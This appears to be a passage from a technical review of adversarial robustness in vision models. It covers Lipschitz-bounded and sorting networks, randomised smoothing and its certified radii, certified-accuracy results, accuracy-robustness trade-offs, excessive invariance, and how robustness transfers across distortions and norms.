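The most widely used encoders don't fit this scheme. CLIP's larger versions and DINOv2 are vision transformers, whose attention layers weight each part of an image by products of features from different parts. These layers become more sensitive as the features grow, so no finite L holds for all inputs. Researchers have built replacements for attention that have a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

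### What bounded layers can represent

Todd Huster and colleagues objected in 2018 that ReLU networks with bounded layers are too limited. They proved that such networks can't even represent the absolute value function |x|, although it never changes faster than x.

The usual way for a network to compute |x| is as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which lengthens a change by a factor of √2, and the second adds the two results, which can lengthen it by another √2. The product of these factors is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaling both layers down to a limit of 1 leaves |x|/2. Halving a classifier's slope in this way also halves the gap between its scores, and therefore its certified radius.

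In 2019, Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse replaced rectification with sorting. A sorting activation divides a layer's outputs into groups and puts each group in order. This only rearranges the numbers, so it discards none of them and can't increase the difference between two inputs. For example, if the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns this into |x|. Both layers have a sensitivity limit of exactly 1.

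Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 if they are deep enough. Cohen, Huster and Cohen then proved that three layers are enough if each sort covers the whole layer. Both proofs use the ℓ∞ norm to measure changes, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm of the certified radius.

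Rectified units can also overcome Huster's objection if the layer adds its input to its output. The function x − 2 max(0, x) equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Davide Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual networks built this way can also approximate every such function.

These theorems cover functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues note that it is unknown whether the theorems extend to functions with many outputs, such as an embedding. The theorems also do not establish whether training will find the approximation. The limit seems to allow accurate classifiers, since Finlay and colleagues calculate that fitting the labels of CIFAR-10 requires a Lipschitz constant of only 0.36. But a function that fits known images may still do badly on new ones.

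### Errors in the software behind a proof

A certificate depends on the accuracy of the program that computes it. The power method, a common way to find a layer's largest singular value, repeatedly applies the layer to a vector and measures how much it grows. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the true value is 1.2 in each of ten layers and the program stops at 1.1, the certified radius is 2.4 times as large as it should be. Gram iteration approaches the true value from above, so stopping early doesn't make the radius too large.

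Batch normalisation rescales a layer's output and so changes the bound on that layer's sensitivity. Finlay and colleagues found that, of four published methods that penalise these bounds, including Parseval networks, only one accounted for this.

Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues wrote a formally verified certifier and exposed flaws in the reference software for GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, a model had certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 for 98.42% of MNIST test images, yet attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allow. LipNeXt's use of low-precision arithmetic to speed up training raises a similar concern.

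### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certified radius without any bound on the layers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived its standard form in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and outputs the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label of the smoothed classifier can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

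R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast the vote can change. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Because the new cloud overlaps the old one, Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most d/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) can rise by at most d/σ, for any network. In the example, a perturbation of length 1.16 is 2.33σ long, just enough to bring both to zero, where the two labels tie.

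A flat decision boundary attains this limit. If the boundary lies at distance d from the image, p_A is Φ(d/σ), and with two classes the formula gives exactly d. So no formula that uses only p_A and p_B could guarantee a larger radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes this radius as the strongest known for ℓ2.

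The exact probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them by sampling. It uses a cautious lower limit for p_A, and one minus that limit as the upper limit for p_B. Suppose that all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label and we accept a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. We can then conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 unanimous copies takes a hundred times as much computation but raises this limit by just over half, to 1.90.

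Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. Certificates for a layer-bounded network have no sampling error, but they can still be false if the software or arithmetic is incorrect.

### Stability training for a smoothed classifier

Smoothing works with any network, but an ordinary one classifies very noisy images badly, so its predictions spread over many labels. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 when p_A is 0.8, 0.64 when it is 0.9, and 1.16 when it is 0.99. The network has to learn to give noisy copies of an image the same label.

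Li, Chen and colleagues used stability training for this purpose in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2019), with the same loss that Zheng and colleagues used for classifiers. The task loss trains the network to label the clean image correctly, and the stability loss trains it to give the noisy copies the same label. This raises p_A, the quantity on which the proof depends. Zheng and colleagues used noise as a stand-in for compression and cropping, whereas a smoothed classifier receives the same kind of noise after training, because every vote comes from a noisy copy.

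Li and colleagues derived their own certified radius from the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. In the example above, their radius is about 0.95, while the formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gives 1.16. Stability training works with either formula because both radii grow with p_A.

### Guarantees for embeddings

A Lipschitz constant L applies more directly to an embedding than to a predicted label, because a perturbation δ can't move the embedding by more than L‖δ‖₂. A match is safe as long as this bound is smaller than its margin from the threshold. Dividing the embedding by its own length weakens this guarantee when the original vector is short. If that length is 0.2, a small movement can become five times as large.

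*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022), by Pautov and colleagues, applies smoothing to embeddings by averaging the vectors of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If every individual embedding has length 1, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.14 can then move the average by at most 0.23. *Center Smoothing* (2021), by Kumar and Goldstein, replaces the average with the centre of a small ball that holds at least half of the noisy embeddings, and certifies how far this centre can move.

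These limits soon stop being useful for larger images. Raising every value of a 224 × 224 image by one brightness step is a perturbation of length 1.52. The certificate then guarantees that the averaged embedding moves by at most 2.4, but two such embeddings can never be more than 2 apart, so the guarantee adds no information. A search engine would also have to use averaged embeddings for its stored images, and averaging over strong noise may bring the embeddings of different images closer together.

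### Certified accuracy and the size of the radii

Hu and colleagues report the highest recent certified accuracies for layer-bounded networks. The last column of the table shows how much each value in an image would change, in steps on the 0 to 255 scale, if a perturbation of the given length were spread evenly over all the values. For ImageNet, this assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change per pixel value |
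| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% | 1.3 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9 steps |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09 steps |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66 steps |

The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model. Such images raised the certified accuracy of a smaller LipNeXt at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

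On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each radius. They claim a 3-point improvement at a radius of 36/255, but the gain is half a point over BRONet, a 2025 network in their own table that has 86 million parameters and reached 40.7% with the help of generated images. At a radius of 1, the lead over the earlier network in the comparison is clearer, 22.4% against 14.2%, though that network has only 51 million parameters.

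Smoothing has done much better on ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification and certified 71% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This radius is more than three times the shorter one in the table, yet the accuracy is higher. However, each certificate takes thousands of classifications and carries a small risk of error.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a more recent smoothing method that is fast enough for small devices. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3 was 75.7% on one device and 77.0% on another. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and a radius of 3 is just enough to turn one black pixel white. These results aren't comparable with the ℓ2 figures.

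Adversarially trained networks score higher than certified ones, but their robustness is not proven. The best entry on RobustBench kept 87.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's certified 55.8% at 0.42. Because these are different networks, the gap reflects both how robust each one is and how much of LipNeXt's robustness can be proved.

All the ℓ2 radii in the table are small compared with the changes made by ordinary image handling. Turning a single black pixel white changes an image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.73, which is more than any of these radii. A JPEG copy of a 224 × 224 image that differs from the original by a root mean square of two intensity steps is 3.0 away, three times the largest radius certified for ImageNet in the table.

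## What stability costs and how far it carries over

Most stabilised networks lose some accuracy on clean images. This happened with both the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues and the certified network LipNeXt. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is inherent in the image data or could be avoided with better training.

### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

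*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a two-class problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

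With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move this mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, whose size is 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

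Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of 10,000 clean inputs right, and the strong feature points to the wrong class in about 500 of them. The classifier makes only 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of these 500 cases, or 80%. When an attacker reverses the weak features, the 9,500 inputs with a correct strong feature look just like those 500 did. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most 1,900 inputs right, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is correct with probability p (95% here), a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. With the same p, a clean accuracy of 96% gives a limit of 76%.

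More training data can't remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to the best possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

### How far apart real classes are

The example depends on classes that overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real classes overlap. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

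| Data set | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual perturbation budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, so no image can be within the budget of two classes at once.

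Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust to perturbations smaller than r. It can assign each input the class of the nearest original image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its original and more than r from every image of another class, so the prediction does not change. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

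However, constructing this classifier requires every possible image of each class. A network is trained on only some of these images, and a new photograph of a dog may be closer to a training photograph of a ship than to any of the training photographs of dogs. Separation is also weak evidence that a network can learn the labels. If we filled 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size with random pixel values and gave them random labels, the classes would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, but nobody could predict the label of a new image. The measurements show that overlapping classes don't force the loss of accuracy on these data sets, but not how many images a network needs to find the robust classifier.

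The training results suggest that it needs many. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and a 10-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
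| TRADES (β = 6) | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES (β = 6) with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

Adversarial training produced a network that was accurate and robust on the training images but lost half of its robust accuracy on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than from the data. Dropout narrowed the difference in accuracy between training and test images. It improved robustness for TRADES but slightly lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

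### More data and larger networks

Later results partly support this view. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a larger network on far more images, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came within about a point of that of an ordinarily trained network with neither advantage. Its accuracy under attack was still 20 points lower than its clean accuracy.

Improving accuracy without training for robustness can make networks easier to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and fits a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the perturbations that fool them. On the ℓ∞ curve, this size falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The paper suggests that networks must become more sensitive to small differences, such as those between dog breeds, to become more accurate. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate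 the effect of accuracy.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports the opposite trend for size. In its fitted formula, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points. But that rate is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks, ImageNet-C and other altered images, most of which do not seem to have been optimised to fool the network. The two results are compatible if larger and more accurate networks are more robust to ordinary distortions but remain easy to fool deliberately.

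More computation after training doesn't automatically help either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation can improve vision-language models' answers on clean data without improving them on adversarial data. It reports large gains in robustness when training had prepared the model to use the extra computation to resist attacks, but it tested mostly small models.

### Ignoring changes that matter

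A network can also be too stable. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can be run backwards to recover the image. On ImageNet, the first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class probabilities of the first.

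The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of VGG-19 and ResNet-18, so the effect wasn't due to a poor classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues obtained nearly the same effect by using Sabour and colleagues' embedding attack on an ordinary ResNet-152. They blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored outputs, and training the network to make that classifier fail.

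One altered image can show both faults. Sabour and colleagues faintly altered a photograph of a car so that the encoder gave it the embedding of a dog. The encoder was too sensitive to the faint change and not sensitive enough to the large difference between the car and the dog.

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that turn one handwritten digit into another while staying within the size limits used in adversarial training. Their program took a digit from the MNIST test set, found the most similar training image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the pixels towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images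 each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Successful changes, program | Successful changes, by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When people give an altered image a new label, a classifier should too. On images that a program had successfully altered in this way within a perturbation budget of 0.3, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. This comparison uses only about 20 images, but agreement with people also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger perturbations.

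A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation budget of 0.4 agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even where people now saw another digit.

These results also qualify the measurements of Yang and colleagues by showing that distances within MNIST overstate how far apart the classes are. Images of different digits in the data set are at least 0.737 apart, which seems to make every perturbation below 0.368 safe. At a perturbation of 0.3, however, people changed their labels for about a quarter of the digits. The altered digits are legible but don't occur in MNIST, so the measured distances don't account for them.

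A network can learn too much stability without losing test accuracy because some stable features predict the label only within the data set. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and small perturbations hardly change it, but it doesn't define an 8. Training with small rotations and shifts as well as perturbations made networks agree with people more often, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary one.

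The effect is harder to measure in photographs, where networks withstand only much smaller perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph using a change of ℓ2 length 19, about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on a 224 × 224 image. A network whose output stayed the same under every change of this length would give both images the same label. They also cite a pattern of ℓ∞ size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain.

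### Small differences in a search engine

Search and near-duplicate detection often depend on smaller differences than classification does. Suppose two scanned invoices are identical except for one digit, and 30 pixels are black in one and white in the other. The ℓ2 distance between them is √90, or about 9.5. If changing an encoder's input by a distance of up to 12.2 never moves the embedding by more than 0.1, the invoices' embeddings are at most 0.1 apart, and a near-duplicate detector with a threshold of 0.5 will label them duplicates. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly notes that when two close training images have different labels, a classifier must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

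Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 doesn't require the encoder to ignore the changed digit, because the digit alters some pixel values by the full range. But this training can suppress faint details, such as a pale shadow that distinguishes two X-ray images. If the images differ by at most 8/255 at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. FARE trains the encoder to place this halfway image close to the original embeddings of both X-rays. If those embeddings are 0.6 apart, the halfway image's embedding must be at least 0.3 from one of them, so it can't match both.

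No simple choice of norm avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classification. A nearest-neighbour search using such a distance would be a perfect classifier. In practice, the perturbation budget has to depend on the smallest difference that matters, which is much smaller for invoices than for holiday photographs.

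Robust training may still prevent some false matches. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others, who found it hard to construct images that differ in content but get nearly equal class scores from a robust network. Sabour and colleagues had easily matched the features of such images in an ordinary network. A robust encoder might therefore be harder to fool with an unrelated picture but less able to tell two almost identical pictures apart.

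### From one distortion to another

Training on one distortion often gives little protection against another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network on one kind of distortion, tested it on all of them, and compared the results with those of people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

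The networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance under uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one of two types of noise. The networks did well on every kind of image they had trained on, but they were 11 to 14% accurate on images with the noise left out of their training. Random guessing gives 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeds 70%.

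Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis had much better results on CIFAR-10, where training with Gaussian noise also protected against other kinds of noise. The difference may come from the test images. Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise to greyscale images with 30% of their original contrast, and this combination removes far more information than the noise alone. Laermann and colleagues also found that robustness carried over between similar distortions, but not from noise to rotation.

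The problem also affects vision transformers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes tests of a ViT-B/16 classifier fine-tuned on either blurred or noisy images, which are ordinary distortions despite the word "adversarial" in the title. Training on one distortion made almost no difference to accuracy under the other, and neither kind of training harmed accuracy on clean images.

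Robustness to a known distortion seems to carry over more easily to new kinds of images. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) presents encoders trained on 100 ImageNet classes, each for one family of distortions. Under the stronger of two Gaussian blurs, accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 80.1% for a supervised baseline. The paper reports that the encoders also worked well on aerial and medical images after further training with the same kind of distortion. This is useful when the kind of distortion is known in advance, but it is not evidence of robustness to other distortions.

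### From one norm to another

Robustness to chosen perturbations is also specific to the kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for the problem with one strong and many weak features. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all the weak features by changing each of them slightly. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes are limited in total size, can instead concentrate them on the strong feature and reverse it.

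An attacked input with a positive strong feature and weak features that average −0.03 could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one wrong. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add to at most 100%, which guessing also achieves.

A better compromise is possible on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 7.84. For the last column, the attacker could choose whichever norm worked better on each image.

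| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Either attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 perturbations | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on both kinds of perturbation gave an accuracy of 61.1%, only about 5 points below the 66.2% that would be possible if the two did not conflict. Computation grows with the number of perturbation types, because every training step has to search for a perturbation of each type.

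Rotations and shifts are less like the perturbations used in ℓ∞ training. When an attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels, the ordinary network was 5.9% accurate and the ℓ∞-trained network about 9%. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations as well as rotations and shifts raised accuracy against either attack to 65.7%. But accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel perturbation, so protection against each type of change separately doesn't fully protect against both together.

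Training against three norms failed less obviously on MNIST, where the network learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. This blocks small ℓ∞ changes to the black background, but a larger change to a few pixels can still cross the threshold. PGD can't find such a change because the gradient below the threshold is almost zero. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under a gradient-free attack. The best network trained against all three norms had 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them.

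Encoders such as FARE were tested under deliberately chosen perturbations rather than compression, blur or shifts, so how they handle those changes can only be inferred from these results. Light JPEG compression changes most pixel values by only a few steps out of 255, so training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 may well help. A shift or strong blur can change pixel values at edges by much more than that budget, and the low accuracy under rotations and shifts gives little reason to expect protection. The encoder's architecture may also matter. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a finding by Tu and colleagues that architecture strongly affects a CLIP model's sensitivity to blur.

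Robust encoders also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on systems that answer questions about images. Perturbations built on ordinary CLIP almost never worked on systems with adversarially trained encoders, but those built on one robust encoder worked more often on the others. Testing a robust encoder only with perturbations from ordinary CLIP would therefore overstate its protection, since an attacker could use a publicly available robust encoder instead.
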